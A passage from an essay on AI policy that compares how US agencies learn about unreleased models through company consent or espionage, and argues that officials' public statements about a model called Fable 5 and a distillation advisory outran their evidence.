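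Ownership still matters because it determines how an agency gets its evidence. The US government needs the company's consent or a legal threat to see an unreleased American model, and espionage to see an unreleased Chinese one. Consent yields a model that testers can run hundreds of times, on terms the company helped to set. Espionage may yield a memo about how good the model is that the company did not intend the agency to read, though it could be out of date or planted. An agency could reasonably be more confident about what the model can do when it has tested the model with consent, and more confident about what the company says in private when it has relied on espionage.

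How much an agency can observe is a fairly good guide to how much confidence it can justify, but a worse guide to how confident its officials sound. Fable 5 was among the easiest subjects any government has had to assess, because the public was already using it and American and British testers had spent weeks on it. The government could have stated which tasks the bypass made possible, how often it worked and whether weaker models could do the same. Lutnick instead used a legal formula and gave no probability or evidence, and in the distillation advisory three agencies stated the purpose of Chinese companies' strategy as fact. Officials wrote both documents to make someone act, and that aim probably affected the wording more than the quality of the evidence did.
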